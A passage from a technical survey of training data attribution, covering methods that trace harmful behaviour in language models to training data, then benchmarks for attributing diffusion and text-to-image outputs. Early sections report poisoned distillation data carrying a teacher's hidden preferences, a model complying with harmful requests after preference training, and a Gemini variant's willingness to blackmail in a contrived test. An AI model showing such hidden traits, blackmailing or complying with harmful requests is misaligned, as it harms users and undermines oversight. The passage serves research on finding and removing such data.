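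In the opinion and medical-advice data, the two fast scores were better than ordinary influence functions at finding the examples that made Qwen malicious. On the mathematics mistakes, where a wrong sum does not look malicious, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. Both scores are derived as approximations to influence on the trait. But the derivation replaces two large matrices with the identity matrix, and neither score agreed closely with ordinary influence functions, so their success does not show that they estimate the effect of removing an example. They work when harmful training examples resemble the harmful behaviour, which is often enough for filtering.

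The score that needs the least compute also did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2 to 3 per cent of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. However, all three malice scores are very low on a scale of 100.

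### A harmful habit that nobody planted

Researchers deliberately included most of the harmful data in these benchmarks. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a fault that arose during ordinary training of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. The developers had trained the model on 378,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the accepted answer in each pair to the rejected one. Afterwards, it complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when they included an instruction about format, such as a 50-word limit.

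Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers matched the direction of that average. Many of the top pairs looked mislabelled, because the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

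Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers on 120 held-out prompts by 63 per cent, without lowering scores for mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the two answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 per cent. Both reductions were larger than those from an adapted version of LESS or a language model that judged each answer's toxicity. Those two methods did better for the smallest removals.

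Once the direction was available, ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The result supports using activations for this job, but it does not show what share of the 30,000 pairs had any effect. Removing every pair with answers from four of the 20 language models that wrote the data worked even better, with a reduction of 84 per cent. When a fault comes mostly from a few sources, a developer may not need scores for individual examples.

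### Traits that no single document displays

A classifier can find harmful text only if the harm is visible. In distillation, where developers train a student model on answers written by a teacher model, it often isn't. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* examines three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out answers with undesirable properties often worked poorly, and the researchers traced the date confusion and the willingness to blackmail largely to an unexpected transfer from the teacher.

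In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) studied the problem using Phantom Transfer, a dataset in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary prompts. The dataset has a poisoned and a clean version, so researchers can replace a chosen answer with its clean counterpart and retrain the student. The ground truth is the resulting change in the student's behaviour, because labels would not help rank poisoned answers that all come from the same biased teacher.

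The numbers available for this experiment come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by a language model, so they are less reliable than figures from the researchers. According to this summary, the teacher and student were both Gemma 3 12B, and the hidden preferences were for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The table gives the percentage of the student's answers that mentioned the preferred subject.

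| How the answers to replace were chosen | 1% of poisoned data made clean | 50% of clean data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic, the researchers' new method | 31 | 66 |
| MAGIC | 37 | 9 |
| Language model as judge | 54 | 5 |
| Random choice | 61 | 0 |

The fully poisoned data gave a rate of 63 per cent, so a judge that read the answers was only moderately better than chance at choosing which to replace. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, did much better. If the figures are right, compute-intensive attribution is worth using for this kind of task. According to the summary, the researchers also consider Phantom Transfer unrealistically favourable and expect the methods to be hard to apply to the largest models.

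In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They used gradients to estimate how strongly training on each number would push the model towards naming a certain animal as its favourite. They then trained a new copy on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the loss. This changed which animal the model named, although no animal appeared in the training data.

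The result is preliminary, and Long and Paulo do not know why it works. They found that the most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in seed or data order. A classifier that uses only the training data would give the same output for every run, so it could not have found the numbers that worked best for each one.

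## Diffusion models retrained from scratch

Researchers have retrained small image models from scratch hundreds of times on reduced data, because each run takes little computation. Most tests that retrain language models that many times cover only fine-tuning. But a diffusion model generates an image over many steps and gives no simple probability for the result, so researchers must first choose which quantity to attribute to the training data.

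### How a picture forms

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix random noise n into a training picture x at a randomly chosen level t:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n

There are typically 1,000 noise levels, and aₜ falls from almost 1 at the lowest to almost 0 at the highest. The network learns to predict n from the noisy picture and the level. To generate a new picture, a sampler works down from the highest level to the lowest.

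Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, found that a feature of the picture can settle within a small part of the generation process. They took a picture of a horse generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10, went back to the unfinished picture at various steps and completed it many times. The steps count down from 1,000, and the share of completed pictures that a classifier recognised as horses rose steeply between about steps 650 and 500. The most influential training pictures also changed. Those that supported the output began to show horses around step 575, and those that worked against it began to show horses after about step 500. Some training pictures helped at early steps and hurt at later ones.

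### Four possible measurements

- **The training loss on the finished picture.** Researchers add fresh noise to the picture at many levels and average the squared errors of the network's predictions. This is easy to calculate, but a low loss does not mean that the model would draw this picture from a given starting noise.
- **The likelihood bound.** A weighted sum of the same errors limits how improbable the picture can be under the model. The weights emphasise low noise levels, where the model fills in fine detail.
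- **The state at one step.** Georgiev and colleagues attribute the range of pictures that the model could still produce from an unfinished one. This can separate the training pictures behind a horse from those behind its background, but it gives a different ranking for each step.
- **The picture itself.** Researchers retrain the model, start the sampler from the same noise and compare the new picture with the old one. This comes closest to what an artist or a copyright holder would ask about, but it requires a retrained model and a way of measuring how different two pictures are.

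Georgiev and colleagues tested their attributions by retraining on random subsets of the data and by retraining without the most influential training pictures, and report that the attributions held up in both tests. They note that testing with random subsets takes less computation, because the same retrained models can be used for every generated picture and every attribution method.

### The linear datamodeling score on small pictures

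Later studies mostly follow the procedure in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023). They use the training loss as the measurement and train three models with different seeds on each random subset. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to three datasets, including CIFAR-2 (a small part of CIFAR-10) and CelebA (photographs of faces), with 64 random halves of each.

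| Dataset | Picture size | Model parameters | Random halves | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (5,000 pictures) | 32 × 32 | 35.7 million | 64 | 192 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 pictures) | 32 × 32 | 35.7 million | 64 | 192 |
| CelebA | 64 × 64 | 118.8 million | 64 | 192 |

The queries were 1,000 held-out pictures and 1,000 generated ones. The next table gives the LDS for each set. D-TRAK is Zheng and colleagues' variant of TRAK, and NDA is Zhao and colleagues' own method. CLIP, a network that encodes pictures by their content, serves as a baseline that ignores the diffusion model.

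| Method | CIFAR-2, held-out | CIFAR-2, generated | CIFAR-10, held-out | CIFAR-10, generated | CelebA, held-out | CelebA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-TRAK | 0.268 | 0.188 | 0.147 | 0.111 | 0.228 | 0.168 |
| NDA | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.169 | 0.139 |
| TRAK | 0.114 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.113 | 0.070 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.085 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.109 | 0.030 |
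| Pixel similarity | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.044 |
| TracIn | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.039 |

People usually want to trace generated images, but the best methods did worse on these than on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, TRAK did about as well as comparing raw pixels, and gradient similarity was nearly useless.

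NDA never looks at the model. It starts from the formula for an ideal denoiser, which would rebuild a noisy picture as a weighted average of the training pictures, with the largest weights on those closest to it. Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to small patches. If p is a patch of the noisy picture and u a patch from a training picture, the weight of u is proportional to

exp( −‖p − √aₜ · u‖² / (2(1 − aₜ)) )

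They scale the weights for each patch p to sum to 1, then add up the largest weights from each training picture. They chose the patch sizes and other settings using the LDS on held-out pictures, and used the same settings for the generated pictures.

NDA would give the same scores for any model trained on these pictures, yet it clearly outperformed TRAK on all three datasets. This makes sense because the ground truth is averaged over seeds and comes from models with the same design, so it mostly reflects which training pictures affect such models in general. A high LDS in this setting is therefore not evidence that a method has captured anything specific to one model.

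### An unjustified measurement that scored higher

Zheng and colleagues first used TRAK with the gradient of the training loss, the most natural choice because the test measures how that loss changes on a picture. They then noticed by chance that gradients of other quantities predicted the loss better. The table gives the LDS on CIFAR-2 when they averaged each gradient over 10 or 1,000 noise levels. In every row, the ground truth is the training loss of the retrained models.

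| Quantity whose gradient the method uses | Held-out, 10 levels | Held-out, 1,000 levels | Generated, 10 levels | Generated, 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss (TRAK) | 0.107 | 0.224 | 0.051 | 0.155 |
| Likelihood bound | 0.085 | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.058 |
| Squared size of the output | 0.248 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.239 |
| Average of the output | 0.249 | 0.304 | 0.168 | 0.215 |
| Largest value in the output | 0.052 | 0.223 | 0.040 | 0.159 |

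The squared size of the output is the sum of the squares of all the predicted noise values. It does not depend on the actual noise, so it can't show whether the prediction was right. The average of the output is an even stranger choice, because it reduces the whole prediction to a single number that should usually be close to zero. According to the theory behind TRAK, neither should predict the loss better than the loss's own gradient does. Zheng and colleagues report that D-TRAK also did best by a large margin on CelebA and on Stable Diffusion, a large image model they had fine-tuned on paintings from ArtBench. They wrote that they had no satisfactory explanation.

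Comparing the gradients suggests one. Let F be the network's output and J the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. Then

gradient of the training loss = −2 Jᵀ(n − F)

gradient of the squared output = 2 JᵀF

The loss gradient depends on the remaining error, n − F, which is small in a trained model and varies with the noise. Suppose a single output value has the same derivative with respect to the network's weights for two training pictures. The correct value is 1.00 for both, but the network predicts 0.95 for one and 1.05 for the other. The loss gradient multiplies the shared derivative by −0.10 for the first picture and +0.10 for the second, so the pictures look like opposites. The gradient of the squared output multiplies it by 1.90 and 2.10, so they look alike.

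The sign of the error determines which way a single training step moves the output. But a few errors measured at the end of training are a poor guide to the errors over the whole run, and they add noise to the score. The table fits this explanation. Going from 10 to 1,000 noise levels doubled the LDS of the loss gradient on held-out pictures but raised that of the squared output by less than a third. The squared output still scored higher, so averaging over more noise levels removes only part of its advantage. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where the gradient of the usual loss is close to zero for tokens that the model predicts confidently.

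Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, later derived a method that explains part of the result. They ask how much removing a training picture would change the network's output on noisy versions of the query:

average over noise of w · ‖F(query) − F₋ᵢ(query)‖²

Here F₋ᵢ is the network retrained without picture i, and w is a weight for each noise level. Liu and colleagues approximate the change with gradients, and they replace the thousands of output values with their sum to keep the calculation manageable. That sum is a constant multiple of Zheng and colleagues' average, so one of the unjustified quantities does have a derivation, though for a change in the output instead of the loss. The approximation is rough because changes in different parts of the picture can cancel in the sum.

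### What the anomaly means for the LDS

The loss gradient also did worst when Liu and colleagues ran a removal test on CIFAR-10 and measured the change in the picture. A score of 0.5 in this test means no better than removing pictures at random, and 1 is perfect. The summed output scored 0.835, the squared output 0.814 and the training loss 0.757. These results make it less likely that the LDS simply measures the wrong thing.

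The fault seems to lie in the approximations behind the loss gradient. The LDS detected it because it compares predictions with retrained models, but it can't show why a method works. The squared output isn't in the same units as the loss, but this doesn't affect the LDS, which is a rank correlation.

The choice of ground truth is a more serious weakness. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) argues that a change in the loss does not necessarily mean a change in the images the model generates, so it introduces DAS, a method based on the change in the model's predictions. In the removal tests below, DAS beat D-TRAK on both CIFAR-10 and ArtBench.

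The choice of gradient also seems to matter more than the curvature approximation. K-FAC Influence, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies K-FAC to the training loss of diffusion models. When Liu and colleagues used its curvature approximation in their own method, the removal score fell from 0.835 to 0.792. Switching to the loss gradient lowered the score almost twice as much.

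### Redrawing a picture from the same noise

In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) retrained diffusion models from scratch after removing a random 40 per cent of the data. Starting from the same noise, the retrained models generated images very similar to those from the original models. Removal tests rely on this similarity. If removing selected training images changes the output much more than removing random ones does, the selected images probably mattered.

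Zhao and colleagues ran such a test for 60 generated pictures on CIFAR-2 and on CelebA. For each picture, they removed the 1,000 training pictures that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch and generated the picture again with the same seed. They compared the two versions by the distance between their pixel values and by the similarity between their CLIP encodings. A larger distance or a lower similarity means a bigger change.

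| Method | Median pixel distance, CIFAR-2 | CLIP similarity, CIFAR-2 | Median pixel distance, CelebA | CLIP similarity, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | 8.43 | 0.92 | 14.38 | 0.94 |
| D-TRAK | 7.68 | 0.91 | 13.18 | 0.93 |
| CLIP similarity | 6.68 | – | 10.30 | – |

NDA scored best on pixel distance. D-TRAK scored best on CLIP similarity, though only by 0.01, and had also scored best on the LDS. Pixel distance and CLIP may disagree because NDA selects training pictures by comparing pixels. Removing those pictures may therefore change colours and layout more than content, and pixel distance captures changes in colours and layout better than CLIP does.

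Pixel distances also grow with picture size. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so if the distance covers all of them, a distance of 8.43 corresponds to a typical difference of 8.43/√3,072, or 0.15, per value. A CelebA picture has 12,288 values, so its larger distance of 14.38 corresponds to a slightly smaller difference of 0.13 per value.

### Sharing each retraining among twenty pictures

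Serrà and colleagues argue that removal tests are the only reliable way to judge attribution on diffusion models. They say that visual inspection doesn't scale and may not match how the model behaves, that indirect tasks don't measure attribution, and that the LDS has too many known problems. On the LDS they cite, among others, Hu and colleagues, whose criticism of additive scores also applies to removal tests. A removal test also ignores the training pictures ranked below the cut-off and those that worked against the output.

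To save computation, Serrà and colleagues tested generated pictures in groups of 20. For each picture, they took the 2 per cent of the training data that the attribution method ranked highest, then removed all 20 selections together and retrained the model. Six groups covered 120 pictures, so each attribution method needed six retrained models instead of 120. The models had about 100 million parameters and generated 32 × 32 pixel pictures for CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 pixel pictures for ArtBench-10, a collection of paintings in ten styles.

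The AUC score compares each method with random removal. It is the probability that a picture redrawn after the method's removal resembles its original less than one redrawn after random removal does. Suppose the similarities are 0.92 and 0.70 after a method's removal, and 0.95 and 0.90 after random removal. Pairing each of the method's pictures with each of the random ones gives four pairs. The method's picture is less similar to its original in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

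Their own method, MUCS, works in reverse. It takes a copy of the model and trains it to perform badly on the generated picture while continuing to train it on the original data. It then ranks the training pictures by how much their loss rose, relative to the size of the loss:

(new loss − old loss) / (new loss + old loss)

Both losses use the same noise, because differences between random draws would otherwise drown out the effect.

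Liu and colleagues repeated this test and added two methods. TID is the gradient method based on the summed output. TIDE is a small network trained to predict TID's ranking from the diffusion model's activations. The table gives the AUC, averaged over four measures of similarity between pictures. DINO, like CLIP, is a general image encoder.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | ArtBench-10, Serrà and colleagues | ArtBench-10, Liu and colleagues |
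|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.613 | 0.654 | 0.590 |
| DINO similarity | 0.630 | 0.631 | 0.576 | 0.567 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.748 | 0.720 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.850 |
| TID | – | 0.835 | – | 0.889 |
| TIDE | – | 0.858 | – | 0.850 |

The two studies found similar results, although they share an author and much of their code. On CIFAR-10, the gaps between MUCS, TID and TIDE are about as large as the standard errors, which range from 0.013 to 0.027. TID's lead on ArtBench-10 is more convincing. Once its network is trained, TIDE takes milliseconds per picture, while MUCS takes about 23 minutes on CIFAR-10. Both studies also ran the test on captioned photographs, where the methods' results were closer together.

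### Influence or instability

A large change in a generated picture after retraining does not by itself prove that the removed training pictures were influential. Georgiev and colleagues' horse appeared within a narrow range of steps, so a slight change to the model might completely change a picture close to such a turning point. The main check is to remove training pictures at random and retrain. If training on less data were enough to cause large changes, random removal would cause them too.

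In Liu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, removing training data at random lowered the similarity between the original and retrained models' pictures by about 2 to 3 per cent, while removal guided by MUCS lowered it by 16 per cent. Random removal took out 33 per cent of the data and MUCS-guided removal took out 31 per cent. They retrained each model with the same seed as the original, which reduced differences unrelated to the data.

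The random control in fact removed the most data of all. When 20 selections of 2 per cent are independent, they cover

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33.2 per cent

of the training set. Attribution methods often choose the same picture for several queries, so they remove fewer different pictures. On ArtBench-10, CLIP removed only 21 per cent and TID 28.5 per cent. This works against the attribution methods, which makes their lead over random removal more convincing. But it complicates comparisons between them, because CLIP's low score may partly reflect the smaller removal. The problem is worse for an older unlearning method called AbU, which scored 0.510 on ArtBench-10. Any two of its selections had about 40 per cent of their pictures in common, compared with 3 per cent for MUCS.

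Another possibility is that a method finds only pictures of the right general kind. On CIFAR-2, 1,000 pictures are a fifth of the training data, and removing that many similar ones could make the model worse at drawing anything like them. Zhao and colleagues describe strong distortions in the redrawn pictures. One of Serrà and colleagues' baselines helps to test this possibility on ArtBench-10. It uses only the style label, so it amounts to choosing at random among paintings in the same style as the query. Its AUC was 0.549, barely above random removal from the whole collection. MUCS reached 0.843, so it must have found something more specific than style.

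Each retraining removes the training data selected for 20 pictures at once, so a picture may change because the model lost the data selected for it, or because it also lost the data selected for the other 19. Redrawing each picture with a model retrained without the data selected for 20 unrelated pictures would separate these two effects, much as Dai and colleagues' comparison between grammatical phenomena did.

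The size of the change is harder to interpret than its presence. The AUC pools all the pictures in a run, so it doesn't compare each picture with its own random control, and some pictures may be less stable than others. If a generated picture changes from one subject to another, its distance from the original will jump, even though the last training picture removed mattered no more than the one before. These distances are therefore good evidence that a group of training pictures mattered, but a poor basis for judging how much each one contributed.

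The groups of images removed are also large. With TIDE on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.784 when Liu and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the data per query to 0.858 at 2 per cent, 0.910 at 3 per cent and 0.938 at 5 per cent. Even 1 per cent is 500 images for each query, and because 20 queries shared a model, the total removed was many times larger. The tests therefore show very little about what a single training image contributed.

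### Features shared by many pictures

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, avoid the LDS for a different reason. They want to trace one feature of a picture, such as its style or the object it shows. If thousands of training pictures have that feature, a model may learn it from a random half of them, in which case the measurement hardly changes from one subset to another.

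Their method, CADT, runs the network twice on the same noisy picture, once with a label for the feature and once with a reference label. It records how the difference in activations changes across noise levels and looks for training pictures with a similar pattern. They argue that a single score hides these changes. Among 12 pairs of butterfly pictures with nearly equal scores from *Concept-TRAK*, the activation patterns differed more between the two pictures than between repeated runs on one picture with different noise.

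The tests of CADT rely mainly on labels. In one experiment, a model was trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then generated red triangles, which were not in its training data. The correct sources were blue triangles for the shape and red circles for the colour. CADT's ten highest-ranked training images were correct 92 per cent of the time for shape and 94 per cent for colour. D-TRAK was almost always correct for colour but only 1 per cent of the time for shape. The comparison favours CADT because CADT receives the feature in question as an input, while D-TRAK produces one ranking for the whole picture.

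Scoring methods by labels can also reverse their ranking. On CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of each method's top five pictures belonged to the same broader group as the query, such as a family of similar animals. D-TRAK scored 45 per cent and DAS 12 per cent, although DAS had done better in both removal studies. The models and data differ, so the results do not strictly conflict. But a method that is good at finding pictures whose removal matters can evidently still be poor at finding pictures with the right label.

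Zhang and colleagues also retrained models on two styles from ArtBench, this time adapting a pretrained model instead of starting from scratch. They removed one style entirely, and for comparison removed the same number of pictures at random from both. They then measured the training loss on held-out pictures, with identical noise for every model, and calculated

(loss without the style − loss after random removal, for pictures in that style) − (the same difference, for pictures in the other style)

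The subtraction cancels both the effect of having less data and any general damage to the model. The result was 0.0013 for Japanese ukiyo-e prints and 0.0015 for post-impressionism, so removing each style hurt the model's performance on that style more than on others. Both differences are small compared with the loss of about 1 that a model would have if it always predicted zero noise. The experiment also removed pictures by style label, so it does not test CADT's ranking. In a separate experiment, removing the pictures that CADT ranked highest moved the retrained models' parameters further than random removal did, but this does not show whether the models' generated pictures changed.

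## Text-to-image models: added images, styles and captioned photographs

A text-to-image model generates a picture to match a written prompt. It learns from pairs of pictures and captions, and its denoising network receives the text along with the noisy picture and the noise level. The training loss is still the error in the predicted noise, but it also depends on the text. A query therefore consists of a picture and its prompt, and the same picture can have a different loss under another prompt. A training pair can contribute through the look of its picture, through what the model learned about a word from its caption, or through both. In a watercolour of a lighthouse, the lighthouse's shape may come from photographs of lighthouses and the texture from watercolours of other things.

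These models also learn from far more data. Researchers trained Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, on captioned web images from the LAION collections, one with 400 million pairs and another with about five billion. Retraining on that much data for every test is infeasible, so researchers have instead trained a finished model on a few added images, retrained a much smaller model, or left a style out of the fine-tuning data.

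### Adding images to a finished model

Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures with a known source. They tuned each copy on one photograph of an object, or on a small set of pictures in one style. The training captions contained a made-up word, as in "V* cat", which came to stand for the particular cat in the photograph. They then generated new pictures from prompts that included this word, and treated the added images, which they called exemplars, as the source of those pictures.

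Tuning took about six minutes per model, so the researchers could make more than 18,000 models and over four million pictures. They tuned 6,930 of the models on one object photograph each. Another 11,362 learned a style from seven or eight pictures on average. Of these, 255 were tuned on works from Artchive, a website with paintings by well-known artists.

For the test, they mixed the exemplars with a million random LAION images and ranked all of them by similarity to a generated picture. The table gives the share of exemplars in the top ten, averaged over the test sets. "After training" means they fitted an extra layer to the encoder beforehand, using other pairs from the same benchmark.

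| Image encoder | Objects | Objects, after training | Styles | Styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ViT, an image classifier | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| SSCD, a detector of copied images | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A random ranking would score about 0.00001, and all the encoders did far better than that. The encoders did worse when the prompt changed the medium. For one group of objects, DINO found the exemplar for 85 per cent of the pictures from ordinary scene prompts, but for only 57 per cent of those from prompts such as "a watercolor painting of V* cat". The maximum possible score is lower for styles, because the Artchive sets average 12 paintings and a top-ten list cannot include them all.

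None of these encoders analyzes the model that generated the image, and a control experiment suggests that the benchmark mostly tests visual recognition. Wang and colleagues also trained the extra layer on pairs in which the photograph had not been used to train the model. They captioned each photograph automatically and used the original Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the caption. CLIP's average score rose from 0.271 to 0.359 with these pairs, and to 0.363 with an equal number of pairs from tuned models. DINO's score rose from 0.376 to 0.393 with the control pairs and to 0.406 with the tuned-model pairs. Almost all of CLIP's gain, and more than half of DINO's, therefore came from learning to match a photograph to a generated image of the same thing.

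Fine-tuning also exaggerates the effect of a single image. All 125 training steps used only the exemplars, whereas in pretraining the same photograph would be one pair among hundreds of millions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that pretraining images also influence the new pictures, which makes the labels noisy. The benchmark counts a LAION photograph as a wrong answer even if the model learned from it how cats sit.

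The researchers also tuned Stable Diffusion on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 unrelated photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, to see whether the results held for larger additions. Encoders that did well on the original benchmark also tended to do well with up to 100 photographs, but this tendency was weaker at 1,000.

They also converted similarities into percentages of influence. If sᵢ is the similarity of image i to the picture and s₁ is the highest similarity, then

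share of image i = max(0, exp((sᵢ − s₁)/τ) − λ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all images)

They fitted τ and λ on tuned models, whose exemplars they knew, and then applied the formula to ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures. The shares add up to 100 per cent by construction, even for a picture whose sources are spread over millions of images. In the benchmark, they are a reasonable guess at which image was an exemplar, but an ordinary picture has no exemplar, and no one has checked what the percentages measure there.

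### Removing captioned photographs and retraining

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, ran a removal test on a model that Georgiev and colleagues had trained on MSCOCO's 118,287 photographs. For each attribution method and each of 110 generated pictures (the queries), Wang and colleagues removed the K highest-ranked photographs and trained a new model from scratch, called a leave-K-out model. One training run took 16 hours on an A100 processor, and all the MSCOCO experiments took about 77,000 processor hours.

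Only the denoising network was trained from scratch. The text encoder and the component that compresses images came pretrained from Stable Diffusion 2. Removing photographs of skiers therefore did not remove what the text encoder had learned about the word "skier".

Their attribution method, AbU, works in reverse, as MUCS does. With N training pairs, a step size α and a simplified curvature matrix G, the step that unlearns the generated picture is

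θ′ = θ + (α/N) · G⁻¹ · ∇L(q)

and the score of a training pair z is the resulting rise in its loss, L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ). For a very small step, this score is approximately

(α/N) · ∇L(z)ᵀ · G⁻¹ · ∇L(q)

which is the product in the influence formula. The difference is that AbU takes a step of real size and measures the new loss on every training photograph. The curvature matrix was essential, because without it the chosen photographs mattered no more than random ones. Restricting the update to the weights through which the network reads the prompt also improved the results.

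The test measures how much the query's loss rises after retraining, and how much the picture changes when the retrained model generates it again from the same noise and prompt.

*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) later added two methods to the comparison. They are AbU+, which is AbU with EK-FAC as its curvature approximation, and a learned ranking, which is a small network trained to imitate AbU+. The table gives the results for K = 500, which is 0.42 per cent of the photographs.

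| How the 500 photographs were chosen | Rise in loss (thousandths) | Pixel difference (hundredths) | CLIP similarity to the old picture | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.51 | 4.09 | 0.786 | – |
| Similarity of captions (CLIP) | 3.82 | 4.12 | 0.784 | 0.01 seconds |
| Similarity of pictures (DINO) | 4.76 | 4.51 | 0.741 | 0.01 seconds |
| TRAK | 5.18 | 4.67 | 0.765 | 3.8 minutes |
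| Learned ranking | 5.28 | 4.78 | 0.737 | 0.02 seconds |
| D-TRAK | 5.44 | 5.86 | 0.731 | 47 seconds |
| AbU | 5.57 | 5.07 | 0.735 | 2.3 hours |
| AbU+ | 5.83 | 5.64 | 0.715 | 2.3 hours |

Random removal, in the first row, raised the loss by about 3.5 thousandths whether it took out 500 photographs or 4,000, so this rise comes from retraining, not the missing data. That makes sense because the original model generated the picture and fits it better than another model would. Subtracting the 3.5 from the 5.83 for AbU+ leaves only about 2.3 as the effect of removing the chosen photographs.

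AbU beat D-TRAK on the loss by less than one standard error, and D-TRAK changed the pixels more. TRAK did better than DINO on the loss but worse on CLIP similarity. One method can therefore do better than another on the loss but worse on the change in the image, so a claim about influence should state which outcome it refers to.

Wang and colleagues calculated that removing the 500 photographs selected with AbU raised the loss as much as removing 57,500 random ones, almost half the collection. For D-TRAK and DINO, the figures were 55,800 and 44,300. These numbers depend on how redundant the photographs are as well as how good the methods are. Removing almost half of the photographs at random raised the loss by only about 0.002 more than retraining alone did.

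They also checked whether removing photographs made the model worse at a whole subject. In 40 cases, they compared how closely redrawn queries, and redrawn pictures from similar and unrelated prompts, matched their originals. After 500 photographs were removed, the CLIP similarity was 0.72 for the queries, 0.86 for the similar prompts and 0.79 for the unrelated ones. With 4,000 removed, the figures were 0.61, 0.83 and 0.79. Removal damaged the queries most, which is good evidence that AbU finds something more specific than a general category.

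In the test by Serrà and colleagues, AbU barely beat random removal on paintings, and its overlapping selections reduced the amount of data removed. On MSCOCO, each query had its own retrained model, so overlap could not reduce the amount removed. The models and data also differed between the two tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to overlap.

### From hours to milliseconds

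AbU+ took 2.3 hours per query, almost 400 times the 21.5 seconds it took to generate the picture. D-TRAK was faster but needed 30 gigabytes of stored gradients for 19 gigabytes of photographs. Neither would be practical for a service that sells pictures for a few cents each.

To build the learned ranking, Wang and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures and used AbU+ to rank the 10,000 most similar training photographs for each. They then trained a three-layer network on DINO features of the pictures and CLIP features of the text, so that the similarity between its outputs would predict a photograph's rank. Ranking photographs for a new query then takes only a similarity search, which is more than 400,000 times as fast as AbU+.

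The learned ranking kept about three quarters of AbU+'s effect on the loss, measured relative to random removal. The same features achieved about 60 per cent of that effect without any training, and training made no clear difference to the pixel changes. The network learns only the order of the photographs, so its ranking doesn't show how much more the first one matters than the thousandth.

They applied the same procedure to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M. Because AbU+ was too slow to score the whole collection, they first used a CLIP search to pick 100,000 candidates per query, or 0.025 per cent of the images. As before, training made the features much better at predicting AbU+'s ranking. Retraining Stable Diffusion would have taken too much computation, so they measured only agreement with AbU+, and they state that they could not verify the images' true influence.

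For a prompt about a lunar sage and magical owls, AbU+ favoured training images of owls, although the generated picture contained none. Captions may really be that important in a model of this size, or AbU+ may overrate them because it changes only the weights that process the prompt. If it does overrate them, a network that imitates AbU+ would make the same error and still agree closely with it.

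### Removing a whole style

The photographs in a leave-K-out test have nothing in common except their rank for one query. Someone who wants to know what a style or an artist contributed needs to remove a group that they have defined in advance. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, define the score of such a group as

B(query; model trained on everything) − B(query; model trained without the group)

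where B is the likelihood bound, which is higher when a model explains the picture better. A positive score means that the group helped.

Retraining a model for every group would take a lot of compute, so GUDA starts from the full model and unlearns each group. To unlearn a style, it trains the model to make the same predictions for a prompt in that style as the original model makes for the same subject in another style. For example, it replaces "dynamic forms, energetic composition" with "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading". A second loss term keeps the model's predictions for all other styles close to the original ones. Developers can reuse these models for any number of queries.

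Murata and colleagues tested this on unconditional models of CIFAR-10, where the groups are the ten classes, and on UnlearnCanvas, a collection of 60 artistic styles, each with 400 pictures of the same 20 kinds of subject. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures for which the group a method picked as most influential matched the one found using the comparison models. It also gives total running times on one processor.

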